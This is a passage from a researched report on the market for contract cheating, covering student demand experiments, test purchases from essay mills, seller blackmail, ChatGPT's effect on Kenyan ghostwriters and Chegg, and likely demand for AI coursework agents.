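The experiment probably made buying look more attractive than it is, because it promised students that the essay would earn the stated grade. Real buyers had to trust sellers who were often unreliable, and Rigby and colleagues think the fear of getting a bad essay could keep some students who were willing to buy in the experiment out of the real market. That fear should be weaker for students who use an agent and check its work.

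Other features of the experiment lowered demand, though. Its penalty, a zero for the whole course unit, was harsher than many universities' usual penalty for a first offence. Nobody in the sample expected to fail, and failing students presumably have the most to gain from buying. The sessions took place weeks before the deadline, so the experiment did not cover students who have written nothing by the last evening. Those students are probably among the most likely to use an agent.

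Finally, the students were asked about buying one essay for one course. Rigby and colleagues specified a single course because a student may be willing to buy an essay in a subject they struggle with but not in one they enjoy. The study therefore can't show how many students who subscribe to an agent for one difficult course would then use it in their other courses.

### Later studies, including demand for AI

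*Students as consumers* called a study with a much larger sample an obvious next step. No such study seems to have followed, and nobody seems to have run a choice experiment in which students buy the services of a coursework agent. Since the release of ChatGPT, researchers have asked students separately about risk, rules and payment.

*Hey ChatGPT, give me a title for a paper about degree apathy* (Playfoot, Quigley and Thomas, 2024) surveyed 160 psychology undergraduates in the UK in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Of these students, 32% said they would use tools like it to help write an assignment, and 15% said they already had. They also rated how likely they would be to use AI given seven chances of being caught, from 0% to 99%, and seven penalties, from none to expulsion.

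Even with no chance of being caught, students' average answer was only between "slightly" and "moderately" likely. It fell with each increase in risk until about 75%, after which more risk made no difference. Having to redo the assignment put students off, and having to redo it for a bare pass at most put them off further. Harsher penalties added almost nothing, except perhaps expulsion.

This seems to contradict the British essay experiment, in which having to repeat the year mattered much more than getting a zero. But Playfoot and colleagues didn't tell students how likely the penalties were, so students could have imagined that they would certainly be caught. Many were also near the bottom of the scale by the time they reached the harsher penalties, so their answers couldn't fall much further. In both studies, going from no risk to a small risk had a large effect. In the study by Playfoot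 and colleagues, the best predictor of willingness to use AI was indifference to the degree, measured by statements such as "I just want to pass everything". Indifferent students were also the most willing to use it when the risk was low.

The wording probably made these results less clear. Students had to say whether they would use AI to "help" write an assignment, which could mean anything from fixing grammar to generating the whole text. They also had to give their student numbers so that the researchers could look up their grades, which probably made them less willing to admit they would cheat.

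Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, analysed survey answers that 634 students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont in the United States, gave between December 2024 and February 2025. Of these students, 52.5% said they would be likely to use AI if there were no restrictions, but only 13.3% said so if it were banned. The question mentioned no detection rate or penalty, so the ban alone appears to have deterred most of the likely users.

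Each student rated all the policies side by side, though, which encourages people to give the answer they think is expected, that a ban makes a difference. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Carvajal and colleagues that avoided this by showing each student only one policy, chosen at random. In that study, a ban lowered intended use by 21 percentage points among men and 37 among women. So a ban does lower intended use, but for some students the effect may be smaller than the Middlebury figures suggest.

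Students may also understate what they would do under a ban, because they appear to underreport the cheating they have already done. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used a list experiment with undergraduates in Vietnam. Students reported how many activities on a list they had done, but not which ones. Some got a list that included cheating with AI and others got the same list without it, so the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who had cheated with AI. That share was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly.

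Most students don't pay for AI. At Middlebury, 11.4% of the students who used AI paid for any AI service, when a typical subscription cost $20 a month. *Students' Willingness to Pay for Access to ChatGPT* also found that many students would pay nothing and that the rest preferred low prices. These figures reflect the quality of the free versions more than the value of getting coursework done. In Rigby and colleagues' experiment, nobody could get an essay for free. Someone willing to pay £92 to avoid writing one would be unlikely to pay that much if a free chatbot produced something good enough. Sellers of coursework agents also compete with free chatbots, so they probably can't charge nearly as much as students once said they would pay for an essay.

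Demand may also depend on what other students are doing, which the British experiment left out. Rigby and colleagues suspected that as the essay trade grew, more students would tell themselves they had to cheat to keep up. Something similar happens with ordinary AI help for schoolwork. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* describes experiments in which around 2,000 parents of teenagers in the US, Canada and the UK stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. On average, they would pay $1.83 more for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other young people using AI, or about $11 more if 80% used it than if 20% did. These parents had no reason to think of the subscription as cheating. A student deciding whether to hand over a course could be influenced even more by believing that everyone else is doing it, because that belief also makes being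 caught seem less likely.

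## What researchers got when they posed as buyers

Unlike the British students who chose between hypothetical essays, real buyers can't rely on getting the grade on offer, so several researchers have placed orders to see what sellers deliver. The order most like using a coursework agent was for an entire online course.

### A whole course for $917

In 2014, Alvin Malesky and Robert Crow of Western Carolina University in the US set up a ten-week introductory psychology course solely for their research. A company took the course for one student and earned an A (Malesky, Baley and Crow, 2016, *Academic Dishonesty*). *In a Fake Online Class With Students Paid to Cheat* (Wolverton, 2015) describes the set-up in more detail.

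Twelve undergraduates and three graduate students enrolled. All of them had taken a similar course before. The registrar's office gave them false names, student numbers and email addresses, and a third instructor handled contact with them, so the two professors didn't know who was who. About half the students had instructions to cheat and a budget for it. Anyone who cheated without the professors noticing would go into a draw for $350.

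John Baley, then a graduate student in clinical psychology, enrolled as "Joey Sanchez" and looked for a company to take the whole course. About 20 websites kept appearing in his searches, and he wrote to eight. Some sold only single assignments, one wanted nearly $3,000, and two others sent replies so basic that he doubted the companies could earn an A. He chose a company that answered promptly and promised an A for $917, payable in two instalments.

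The company scored almost full marks on the first weekly quiz. After Baley gave it access to the textbook, it completed the quizzes, exams and discussion posts without further input from him, and got an A for every assignment. The only thing it refused to do was give a live video presentation. It sent slides and a script a few hours beforehand, and another graduate student presented them, posing as Joey, so that Baley wouldn't give himself away.

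Malesky and Crow ran the students' work through the plagiarism checker Turnitin, searched for passages on Google, and looked for groups of students taking tests at the same time. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *How Students Cheat in a High-Tech World* (2016), they caught several people plagiarising but missed the paid test-takers, the bought papers and the assignments students had done together. Crow thought the quality of Joey's work was "suspiciously higher" than an average first-year student's, but did not raise it as possible cheating. Malesky, a former law-enforcement officer, saw Joey as "a conscientious and motivated student". Both gave him an A.

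The professors knew that some of the students were cheating, which should have made Joey easier to catch than in an ordinary term. But everyone in the class had studied the subject before, so excellent work was less surprising, and the professors had no earlier work of Joey's for comparison. Baley also picked the most professional company he could find, and the subject was introductory. This single case shows that a careful buyer could get an A this way, but not how often buyers do. Experiments with many markers are a better guide to detection.

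Baley delegated almost the whole course, and a coursework agent would do the same work for much less. At $20 a month, ChatGPT's agent would cost $60 for a course that runs into a third month, about a fifteenth of what the company charged. But the company's staff also kept track of the deadlines for ten weeks without prompting, while a student using a general-purpose agent may still have to remember to start it.

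### Other whole-course deals

The $917 was a fairly normal price. According to Marketplace's *A growing industry caters to college cheats* (2016), at least a dozen companies offered to take a whole course, for as little as $600, and some guaranteed at least a B. Reporters from The Chronicle of Higher Education found more than 200 Craigslist advertisements for the service in seven cities over two days in April 2016.

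One seller in Los Angeles charged $750 for courses with a lot of calculation and $600 for everything else. Another seller based his prices on the university and the grade. He said one client had paid $720 ($90 a week for eight weeks) for a B in remedial English, and another had paid $1,200 ($300 a week for four weeks) for an A in an advanced Asian studies course. These are the sellers' own figures, so the real prices may have been lower. They still suggest that some students were willing to pay several hundred dollars to be rid of a whole course, far more than an agent costs.

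Some of these deals went badly. A careers adviser at a California school district needed 15 credits for a pay rise and enrolled in a graduate course at Arizona State University that required a 19-page paper. He agreed to pay someone on Craigslist $1,000 to take the course and sent $500 upfront. The seller stopped replying, so he filed a claim with PayPal. The seller then threatened to give the university evidence of the arrangement. The adviser dropped the claim and did the course himself.

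In May 2016, an undergraduate at Colorado State University's online campus who was unhappy with the quality of the work also filed a PayPal claim. The stand-in they had hired carried out the threat, sending the instructor the student's name, text messages, screenshots and payment records. The university then checked the internet addresses used for the student's coursework and found more than one. Its provost said such abuses could lead to expulsion, but would not say what happened to this student.

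Reporters hear about deals like these mostly because something went wrong, and Baley's company was the best he could find, so these stories can't show how often buyers get what they were promised. Studies that place several orders give a better idea.

### Essays from the first page of Google

Medway and colleagues chose five essay mills from the first page of Google results and contacted them as "Ryan", a 21-year-old final-year management student who wanted a 2,000-word assignment on branding. They placed three orders, each with a deadline of 15 working days, and asked ten academics who taught the subject to mark the essays they received. The markers did not know where the essays came from.

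| Grade ordered | Price | Delivery | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(i), seller A | £250 | Two days early | 60.3 |
| First, seller B | £170 | Never | None |
| First, seller C | £370.50 | Nine days early | 59.5 |

On average, seller A's essay only just earned the promised 2(i), and seller C's fell about ten marks short of a first. Two of the ten markers gave seller C's essay a first, and seven gave it a lower mark than seller A's, which was £120 cheaper. The extra money therefore bought no visible benefit except speed. The markers also disagreed widely, with marks from 40 to 75 for seller A's essay and from 50 to 85 for seller C's.

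Two essays are too few to say much about the trade. Wendy Sutherland-Smith and Kevin Dullaghan bought 54 assignments in a range of subjects from 18 sites. According to their results, as quoted in Coast Mountain College Library's *Dangers of contract cheating*, 30% of the orders were late, incomplete, poor, in need of revision or not what the buyers had specified, and markers failed 52% of the work.

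If both percentages refer to the same orders, at least a fifth of them looked acceptable on arrival but failed. Students who are weak in the subject have more reason to buy and are less able to spot such failures. Medway and colleagues' two essays did better, perhaps because the researchers ordered high grades from prominent British sites, or perhaps by chance, since there were only two.

### The market for lemons

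In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained what can happen when buyers can't judge quality before paying. His example was used cars. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, which Americans call a lemon, so the price reflects the risk of getting either. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average quality of the cars left for sale falls.

Essays can work in the same way. Suppose a passing essay is worth £150 to a student and a failing one is worth nothing. A competent writer needs £100 per essay, and a careless one needs £20. If half of all sellers are competent but students can't tell which, an essay is worth 0.5 × £150, or £75, on average. At that price the competent writers lose money and leave, while the careless ones make £55 per essay. Students then find that nearly every essay fails, and stop buying. For competent writers to stay in business,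 at least two-thirds of sellers must be competent, because two-thirds of £150 is £100.

The prices in this example are invented, but 48% of the work Sutherland-Smith and Dullaghan ordered was good. At that rate, an essay would be worth £72, and students' dislike of risk would lower that.

Medway and colleagues identified ten kinds of reassurance for students on the five websites, including expert writers, guarantees, customer testimonials and British phone numbers. A bad seller can copy most of these for almost nothing. Seller B, which never delivered, advertised 24-hour customer service. Seller C sent a plagiarism report showing that 6% of the essay overlapped with other texts, but the researchers ran the essay through Turnitin and got 14%.

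Reputation is a weak remedy too. Oxford Law Blogs (2019), discussing trade in general, argues that it punishes only the dishonest sellers who get caught, and that those who supply slightly less quality than they promised are much harder to catch than those who deliver nothing. Essay buyers have the added problem that marking is unpredictable, so a student who gets 50 for an essay that another marker would have given 68 can't easily tell whether to blame the seller.

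On some sites, sellers don't keep an account long enough to earn a reputation. *Commercial contract cheating provision through micro-outsourcing web sites* covers essay sellers on Fiverr, where freelancers offer small jobs. Their advertised price per 1,000 words fell from $31.73 to $5.73, while sellers replaced their accounts increasingly often. Both changes fit a market for lemons, although more competition between sellers could also explain the lower prices.

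Unhappy customers can't easily complain, either. Medway and colleagues got their £170 back through their credit card, but unlike students, they had nothing to hide. People in England and Wales who buy online can usually cancel within 14 days, but this right is hard to enforce against a seller in another country, and the seller may threaten to tell the university about a student who tries.

Yet the essay trade survived, so the lemons problem can't be as severe as in the example. One reason is that some companies check quality themselves. A Kenyan writer told The Chronicle of Higher Education that his pay depended on the customer getting a good grade and he could be fined for a wrong reference or a missed deadline. He gave work to four trainees and checked it word by word.

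The other reason is that a student who has found a competent seller no longer has to guess about quality, which would help explain why so many people who buy once buy again. Uncertainty about quality therefore mainly discourages students from buying for the first time or switching sellers.

### Blackmail

Sellers also face a risk, because a student can refuse to pay once the work is done, and few sellers would take the dispute to court. Sellers can solve this by threatening to expose the student. In a test at Polk State College in Florida, reported by Inside Higher Ed in 2024, staff member Katie Ragsdale hired a company in Pakistan to take a college algebra exam for her. The exam was real, but she wasn't taking the course. The company got her an A for $250 and did not ask for payment in advance.

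Restrictions on the college's credit card then delayed the payment. The company threatened to tell the college and to publish a video of her cheating, and it posted messages and pictures on her friends' Facebook pages. The threats stopped when the college paid by bank transfer. Ragsdale also hired a "tutor" from Reddit, who charged $180 upfront, failed three times to get past the exam's monitoring software, and kept the money. In these two cases, paying afterwards exposed the buyer to threats, but it protected her from losing money to a useless seller, as happened when she paid first.

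Some sellers use threats to get more than the agreed price. Georgia Highlands College's *Scam Alert Online Class and Homework Cheating Services* (2024) warns students about "tutors" who charge a couple of hundred dollars, then demand more for software or research, and turn to extortion if the student refuses. Others, like the Arizona State seller, use threats to silence complaints. Students can face these threats even if they never hand the work in.

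How much this deters students depends on whether they know about it. *Contract cheating and blackmail* (Yorke, Sefcik and Veeran-Colton, 2022) summarises an online exercise with 587 students in Western Australia. Students read about a difficult assignment and chose what to do, then faced a second scenario that included the risk of blackmail. In the first scenario, 2.4% (about 14 students) chose to cheat, and half of them changed their minds after learning of the risk.

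Half is a large effect, but it comes from about seven people, some of whom may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. The finding about awareness is more reliable because it rests on the whole sample. Although 75% of the students knew about contract cheating, about 90% had not known about the risk of blackmail, so few can have been avoiding essay mills for fear of it. Even so, 14 participants said they knew, directly or indirectly, of students whom a cheating service had blackmailed.

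Nearly 70% of the students thought it would be worse for the university to find out than to be blackmailed. The threat works because a student who fears the university more than the blackmailer will pay. Yorke and colleagues therefore want universities to make it easier for students to come forward. Australia's regulator, TEQSA, also encourages students to come forward, explaining in *Student academic misconduct* that a company loses much of its power once the university knows.

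The barrister Daniel Sokol went further and proposed that universities ignore tip-offs from anyone who had threatened or blackmailed the student. *Essay Mills, Blackmail and Expulsion*, in the academic cheating newsletter The Cheat Sheet, objects that this would make buying essays safer. That would be true only for students who knew about both the blackmail and the rule, and most students haven't heard of the blackmail, so the objection seems weak for now. It would become stronger if universities warned every student about blackmail, because the warning would work less well if students also knew that the university would ignore the blackmailer.

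### What would still hold back a student with an agent

Students who use coursework agents can avoid most of the lemons problem, because they can try the software before relying on it. A trial costs little or nothing, whereas it cost £250 to find out whether seller A was any good. Students can also start with work that hardly counts, such as a weekly quiz worth 1% of the grade. If the course site shows the score straight away, they learn within minutes how well the agent did.

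Students will find it harder to test an agent on an essay, because a weak student may not recognise a weak essay and the mark arrives weeks later. So they would probably hand over quizzes and discussion posts first, and essays that count for a lot only after some success. Besides the low price, being able to test an agent first gives students who never used an essay mill a reason to try it.

Buyers of specialist products face more uncertainty than users of the big companies' agents. A new company selling a coursework agent can make the same empty promises as an essay mill, and its product can disappear, as the Einstein agent did. But students can compare it with a well-known general-purpose agent at little cost, which essay buyers could never do, so a seller whose agent performs worse should struggle to charge much.

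Blackmail should also be much rarer with AI agents, partly because no writer is involved. Subscribers usually pay before using the software, so the seller has no debts to collect, and a large AI company would lose far more than it gained by threatening its customers. The risk is higher with small, anonymous sellers, which have less to lose and could use students' names, universities and submitted work for blackmail if they store them.

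If nine in ten students didn't know about blackmail, removing the risk may not raise demand much. It matters more to students who have had a bad experience with a human seller, or whose friends have.

Giving a seller a login is riskier than it may seem, because many universities use one username and password for everything. According to Georgia Highlands College's *Online Cheating Services Can Ruin Your Life* (2025), sellers with a student's login may try to redirect financial aid to an overseas bank account, take out student loans and collect other people's email addresses. Simonds and Gallagher, of the University of Maryland Global Campus, add that a hired stand-in can see classmates' records and may write to them offering the same service.

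A student can use an agent that runs in their own browser without sharing their password, and a big AI company is unlikely to steal a student's loan money. But while the student is logged in, the agent may be able to reach the same pages as a human stand-in. A small seller that asks for the password and logs in from its own computers poses much the same risk as a stranger on Craigslist.

The risk of sharing a login doesn't seem to put many people off. One Craigslist advertisement told students they could trust the seller with their login and password, and sellers who took whole courses for students depended on customers who did. J. Cody Moyer, who runs online education at Polk State, thought it was "highly likely" that some students there gave their login to a cousin. Students who will give a password to a stranger will probably give one to an app. Universities can still warn students about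 the risk, but the danger to financial aid is a much better argument against human stand-ins than against a well-known company's agent.

Students who use agents also leave evidence. The Colorado student's stand-in had text messages, screenshots and payment records, and an AI company may hold an account name, a payment history and the student's instructions. The stand-in was angry and wanted the university to know, but an AI company has no such motive, so its records matter only if someone asks for them or they leak. A second internet address confirmed the Colorado case, but there may not be one when the agent runs on the student's own laptop.

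The university holds students responsible for work submitted under their name, whether they bought it or had an agent do it. An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo. A student who buys an essay can decide not to submit it, while an agent may already have answered the quiz or posted something foolish for the whole class to see. A student who uses an agent can't demand a refund for a bad grade but has lost little or no money. Students in danger of failing anyway may readily accept that risk.

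The low cost of agents could matter most for students who want to outsource far more than one course. Simonds and Gallagher say that hiring someone to complete an entire degree is rare because it costs so much and requires the student to hand over highly sensitive information, including a social security number if federal aid is involved. A student who enrols personally and uses an agent for the coursework avoids both obstacles. Some assessments would still require the student to appear, but the company that took Joey's course offered a script for that, which Baley thought would work for "anyone capable of reading". A presentation followed by unscripted questions would have been harder to fake.

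## What ChatGPT did to the essay trade

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that would write an essay for free. Within two months it had 100 million users. Businesses that had charged students up to several hundred pounds for an essay suddenly had to compete with it. ChatGPT's release is the closest the essay trade has come to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and so allows a comparison of before and after.

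ChatGPT's release was an imperfect natural experiment because students everywhere got access at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. England had banned essay mills earlier that year, and many universities had only recently returned to in-person teaching and exams after the pandemic. Either change could also have driven away some of the trade's customers.

### Visits to essay mills

The longest run of figures comes from Spain. *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, by Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues, tracked web traffic to 44 sites. Visits from ordinary search results surged during the pandemic, probably because students were doing more assessments at home, and fell from 2023 onward as AI tools spread.

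The release of ChatGPT fits the timing of this fall in traffic better than the end of remote teaching does. Spanish universities had mostly gone back to the classroom by autumn 2021, but *Contract Cheating Websites in Spain* (2025), a conference abstract from the Balearic Islands University that covers 63 sites, reports the strongest growth between 2021 and 2023. Traffic therefore seems to have kept rising after classrooms reopened.

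The size of the Spanish decline is uncertain, because the same abstract mentions no fall even though its data run to 2024. The larger set may have included sites that did better, or the fall may have been small compared with the rise before it.

Sales may also have fallen by less than traffic, if the visitors who disappeared were mostly browsing. Advertisements brought fewer people to the 44 sites than ordinary search results did, but those people engaged more with the sites.

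Joseph Thibault has collected similar data on English-language essay mills. He built a database of them so that universities could block them on campus networks. Carrigan reports in *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?* that Thibault found that traffic to these sites had dropped significantly but the sites had not died off. Over the same period, traffic jumped at services that offer students AI writing help, including "humanising", which means rewriting a chatbot's text to read as if a person wrote it.

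Thibault also runs Cursive, a company that sells software for verifying who wrote a text, so he has a commercial interest in essay mills remaining a threat. That makes his finding of a large fall more believable. His finding that the mills survive serves that interest, but the Spanish data and the writers' own accounts support it.

### Writers with fewer orders

Many of the essay writers live in Kenya, where a graduate can often earn more from foreign students' coursework than from an entry-level job. In the months after ChatGPT appeared, several told reporters how much work they were getting.

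Collins, a 27-year-old in the town of Nanyuki, told Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, that he was getting 30 to 40-something assignments a month in 2023, down from 50 to 70 a year earlier. His monthly income fell from $900–$1,200 to $500–$800. At the midpoints of these ranges, he earned about $17 per assignment in both years, so he seems to have lost orders without cutting his prices. Wade Brian, a finance student who wrote for others on the side, lost a larger share of his orders, going from as many as 60 assignments a month in 2022 to barely 10 in March 2023.

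These accounts alone don't prove that ChatGPT took the work, because more writers were also competing for it. Adrian Nyanga, another freelancer, pointed out that many people had joined the trade in the previous few years and that jobs were already getting harder to find. One Facebook group for ghostwriters had about 60,000 members in 2020 and roughly three times as many in 2023, according to KQED's *Before ChatGPT, There Were 'Shadow Scholars'*, a 2025 interview with the makers of a documentary about Kenyan writers. Two writers could therefore each lose half their orders while the total barely changed.

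Some evidence does show students replacing a writer with ChatGPT. In The Standard's *Kenya's academic writing industry threatened as students opt for AI*, a Kenyan law graduate named Osoro says a longtime client had been about to send him an essay but generated it with ChatGPT instead. Demand for freelance writing in general also fell. People Daily's *Kenya’s academic writers scramble as AI takes jobs* summarises a Harvard Business School report that found demand for digital freelancers had dropped by 21% since the launch of AI chatbots, and by 30% in writing. Most of those clients weren't students, so the ban in England and the return of campus exams can't explain the drop.

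The decline was uneven. Langat, a maths graduate who mostly wrote nursing essays, told Context in *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* (2023) that income had "dropped significantly" at the start of 2023, when everyone rushed to try the new tools. By May it had risen again, because some lecturers had learned to recognise AI text. But the recovery doesn't seem to have lasted. About two years later, Benjamin Ngugi, who had been in the business for more than six years, told People Daily that it was now very hard to get work without established clients.

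### Chegg's lost subscribers

Essay mills don't publish financial accounts, but Chegg does. The American company sells subscriptions to worked answers to homework and textbook questions, which some subscribers study from and others copy. Its role in contract cheating is closer to that of a file-sharing site than an essay mill.

Chegg's revenue was $78 million in the third quarter of 2025, 42% less than a year earlier. It fell another 40%, to $46.5 million, in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). That was about 35% of its level in the third quarter of 2024. The company expected even lower revenue in the last quarter of 2026, and its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said that AI had "hit our business hard".

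Almost all of Chegg's latest loss of revenue came from homework help. Revenue from its academic services halved, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million, while revenue from its other business, which teaches languages and job skills, fell only 6%. The comparison is imperfect because Chegg had decided to concentrate on job skills and may have neglected homework help. Google also now puts AI-written answers above many of its search results, so AI has replaced Chegg for some people who would once have clicked through to it, even if they never chose to use a chatbot.

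Estimates of web traffic show a similar pattern. PPC Land's *Chegg loses 61% of web visits as chatbots gain 90.82% YoY* (2026) reports an analysis by OneLittleWeb, a search marketing agency, covering the year to April 2026. Visits to Chegg fell by 61%, compared with 29% for the flashcard site Quizlet and 15% for Grammarly, which corrects and now also generates writing. Visits to chatbots nearly doubled, to 86 billion, but people use chatbots for so many things that hardly any of those visits can have come from former Chegg subscribers. The differences between the three study sites are more informative, because Chegg, which lost the most, is the one that mainly sells answers.

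### Why some essay mills survive

Three months after ChatGPT's release, Thomas Lancaster, who had helped to coin the term "contract cheating" in 2006, predicted in Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘under threat from rise of ChatGPT’* (2023) that quickly written, run-of-the-mill essays "just won't have a market". He thought students might pay more for work they knew a person had written, especially if AI detectors improved, and that sellers might start offering proof that a person had written it. He and Michael Draper expected the trade to move towards checking and correcting AI drafts.

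The last of these predictions was the first to come true. Lancaster later told Turnitin's *How essay mills make it easy to buy an essay* that some students now write a first draft with AI, then hire a writer to check it and rewrite it so that nobody detects the AI. Turnitin sells AI detection and benefits if people think such evasion is common, but the writers describe the same service. Patricia Kingori, the Oxford sociologist who appears in the documentary, told KQED that writers offer to "humanize" students' AI drafts. They charge extra because they have to find the false statements and check every reference. They still offer to write the whole piece, too.

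Students buy these services largely because they are afraid of being caught. Universities differ on what use of AI they allow, and Kingori said that writers exploit this uncertainty to sell their services. Harold, a student in Wisconsin who had spent $1,100 on four essays over two years, told Context that he tried ChatGPT but went back to his African writers after a professor returned the work. His decision fits Carrigan's speculation that universities' alarm about AI may have helped essay mills by making a human writer look like the safer choice.

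Writers with established clients also seem to have lost less work than those who depended on new ones, which fits the earlier finding that most people who buy once buy again. One writer in the documentary had worked for the same student for years and earned enough to buy a car and pay for his sister's university education.

Lancaster's prediction of a premium for human writing has held up less well, because customers can't easily tell whether a writer uses AI. Collins had begun using ChatGPT for work he used to pass to other freelancers, and Osoro let it draft assignments that he then edited. Brian used it only to find sources, since he could lose his credibility and his next orders if he were caught submitting a whole AI essay. As in the market for lemons, students can't detect the hidden defect, here AI use, until the work is done, and perhaps not even then, so they have little reason to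 pay more for a writer like Brian.

Editing has not replaced the lost income either. Kevin, a longtime writer who now generates drafts with AI and sells "premium editing", told People Daily that even this work was inconsistent because everyone was trying to do the same.

Software called humanisers now automates the editing that Kevin does by hand. Newer programs called autotypers feed a finished essay into a document a few words at a time, with invented typos and corrections, so that the document's history looks to a lecturer like a person writing. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era*, a 2026 article from The New York Times, describes a crowded market for both, with videos on TikTok and YouTube telling students that they won't get caught. In 2023 Lancaster had imagined essay mills selling proof of human authorship, but by 2026 software could forge it.

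Premium versions of these tools cost $10 to $20 a month. KQED gives about $8 a page as a typical essay mill price, so a five-page essay would cost about $40. That higher price is hard to justify for an ordinary course essay, but human writers and editors can still compete on specialised work, finding errors the student can't see, and the reassurance of dealing with a person.

Quality used to be one reason to pay a human writer. Draper had seen ChatGPT essays in early 2023 that were "badly wrong", and Carrigan argues that only the models of late 2025 could be expected to produce a good essay from the title alone. Yet students had begun leaving human writers well before then. Many had probably not been getting good essays from them, since markers failed about half of the work in the largest test purchase. Now that AI can handle most written coursework, human sellers can no longer rely on its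 work being poor.

### More outsourcing, or only a new supplier?

Sellers' losses show that some customers left, but not how much work those customers went on to hand over, or whether anyone joined them. An invented example shows how different the possibilities are. Suppose 1,000 students each have ten assignments, and before ChatGPT 40 of them bought two essays each. Then all 40 switch to AI, and one of three things happens:

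| | Students outsourcing | Assignments outsourced | Orders at essay mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| The same students outsource as much as before | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| The same students outsource everything | 40 | 400 | 0 |
| 100 more students join them, at two assignments each | 140 | 280 | 0 |

Essay mills lose all their orders in every case. A survey of whether students have ever outsourced an assignment would detect the new recruits in the last row but not the fivefold increase in the row above, because the same 40 students would answer yes.

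Most surveys since 2022 have asked an even looser question, whether students use AI. Rest of World and Context both cite a January 2023 survey of more than 1,000 American students by Study.com, an online learning platform. More than 89% said they had used ChatGPT for help with homework, and 53% had used it to write an essay, though it was less than two months old. Both figures are far above the 15% that Playfoot and colleagues found in the UK that March. The two surveys differ in country and wording, and the American one probably also overrepresented early enthusiasts.

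More recent figures separate using AI from cheating with it more clearly. According to The Star, about two-thirds of American students regularly use AI for schoolwork, while about 9% admitted outright cheating in one large study. Jenny Maxwell, head of education at the company that makes Grammarly, estimated that about 10% of students' AI use is cheating. Her company's products can write an essay and then disguise it, and her estimate counts uses of AI instead of students, so it doesn't corroborate the 9% figure.

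Other survey answers fall somewhere between use and cheating. *Alarm as AI replaces studying for Kenyan university students* (The East African, 2025) reports a survey in which 90% of university students in Kenya regularly used AI tools and nearly a third said that chatbots had "somewhat replaced" studying. A student who has stopped studying may still write every assignment, while another may do all the reading and then paste in a chatbot's essay to meet a deadline. Only the second student has outsourced an assignment, but the first may have learned less.

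The 9% figure is probably too low, since students hide cheating with AI as they hide other kinds. If American students hid it as much as those in the Vietnamese list experiment, the true figure would be about 25%, though nobody has shown that they do.

Even if a quarter of students cheated with AI, cheating might not have grown overall, because some of them would have cheated in another way without it. To find out whether it grew, researchers need to ask the same questions before and after ChatGPT's launch, and two sets of surveys come close to doing this. Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford University compared cheating in US high schools before and after the launch and found no surge. But their later data came from ChatGPT's first months, when many teenagers had barely tried it.

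The other set is the Western Sydney plagiarism survey, whose 2024 round came almost two years after ChatGPT's launch. Plagiarism in the survey had been falling since well before the launch, so the fall can't show that AI reduced cheating, but it is evidence against a large increase in the number of students breaking the rules. Most of the 14% who used AI text without acknowledging it had also plagiarised in other ways, so AI seems mainly to have given a new method to students who were already willing to copy.

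Most students who used AI text without saying so had probably never paid a ghostwriter. Even if all of the 2% to 8% of Australian students who have ever paid for an assignment had switched to AI, they would account for at most a little over half of the 14%. For those who hadn't paid, the chatbot replaced careless paraphrasing, copying from a website or, occasionally, their own work. Some will have gone from copying a paragraph to submitting a whole generated essay. That would not change how many students plagiarise in the survey's results, although they would have done much less of the work.

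Many American institutions have seen a sharp rise in misconduct cases, much of it related to AI, which seems to contradict the surveys. But the rise could come from lecturers looking harder. A lecturer who would never have suspected a competent ghostwritten essay may report an essay that sounds like a chatbot, and AI detectors sometimes flag honest students. Three-quarters of the professors in a recent College Board survey reported that their students were using AI to write, which can mean anything from outlining to having AI write the whole essay.

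The evidence up to 2024 therefore suggests a change of supplier more than a large rise in the number of students who cheat. Each of those students may have started handing over much more work, but these surveys could hardly have detected that.

### What to expect from agents

Sellers of human help will probably lose customers to coursework agents quickly. Students will accept a flawed substitute if it is free and immediate. Kenyan writers noticed ChatGPT's effect within a few months, even though in early 2023 it made bad mistakes and students had to do all the copying and pasting themselves.

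The people most exposed this time are those who work inside students' accounts. Collins sometimes had direct access to college portals, where he submitted tests, joined group discussions and wrote to professors as the student. In 2023 a chatbot could draft those posts, but it couldn't log in and submit them the way an agent can. Human stand-ins should keep work longest on tasks where someone must be seen or heard, such as the live presentation that Joey Sanchez's company refused to give.

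Once ChatGPT made essay text free, customers still paid for editors, humanisers and autotypers to hide where it came from. Sellers of agents may likewise include the coursework for free and charge for disguising it, for example by having the agent answer a quiz at a believable pace or spread the work over a week. If so, the price of an agent would depend less on how well it writes than on how worried students are about detection. Stricter checking by universities could then raise the price of evasion and also create more customers for it.

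Advertising could make the switch faster than it was with essay mills, which had to reach students who were often wary of them. In one of more than a dozen TikTok videos about Perplexity's Comet browser, a young woman showed it doing an entire high school lab report for her and called it "magic". Perplexity said it had cut ties with an advertising agency that had "taken liberties". A student watching would have learned that a familiar app could do a whole assignment, with no need to search for a cheating service.

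None of this shows how many students will let an agent do a whole course. Falling revenue at essay mills or Chegg will be a poor measure of this, because it doesn't count students who never paid either of them. The usual question about cheating with AI will also be a poor measure, because a student who pasted in one paragraph and a student who never opened the course site would both answer yes.

A better survey would ask how many of last term's graded tasks the student submitted without reading them, and what the student would have done without the software. The second question matters because an agent adds a whole course of outsourced work if it replaces the student's own effort, but none if it replaces a $600 stand-in. A list experiment could get more honest answers. Researchers would also need to ask soon, because the comparison with the years before agents gets harder as students' memories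 fade.

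## Whether handing work to software feels like cheating

Half the students in the British experiment refused every essay, and by the model's estimate many would have refused a free one. Students who only disliked the price of an essay mill, or having to deal with a stranger, have little reason to avoid software, but those who think it wrong to hand in work they didn't do may feel the same way about using an agent.

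### Why most students don't buy

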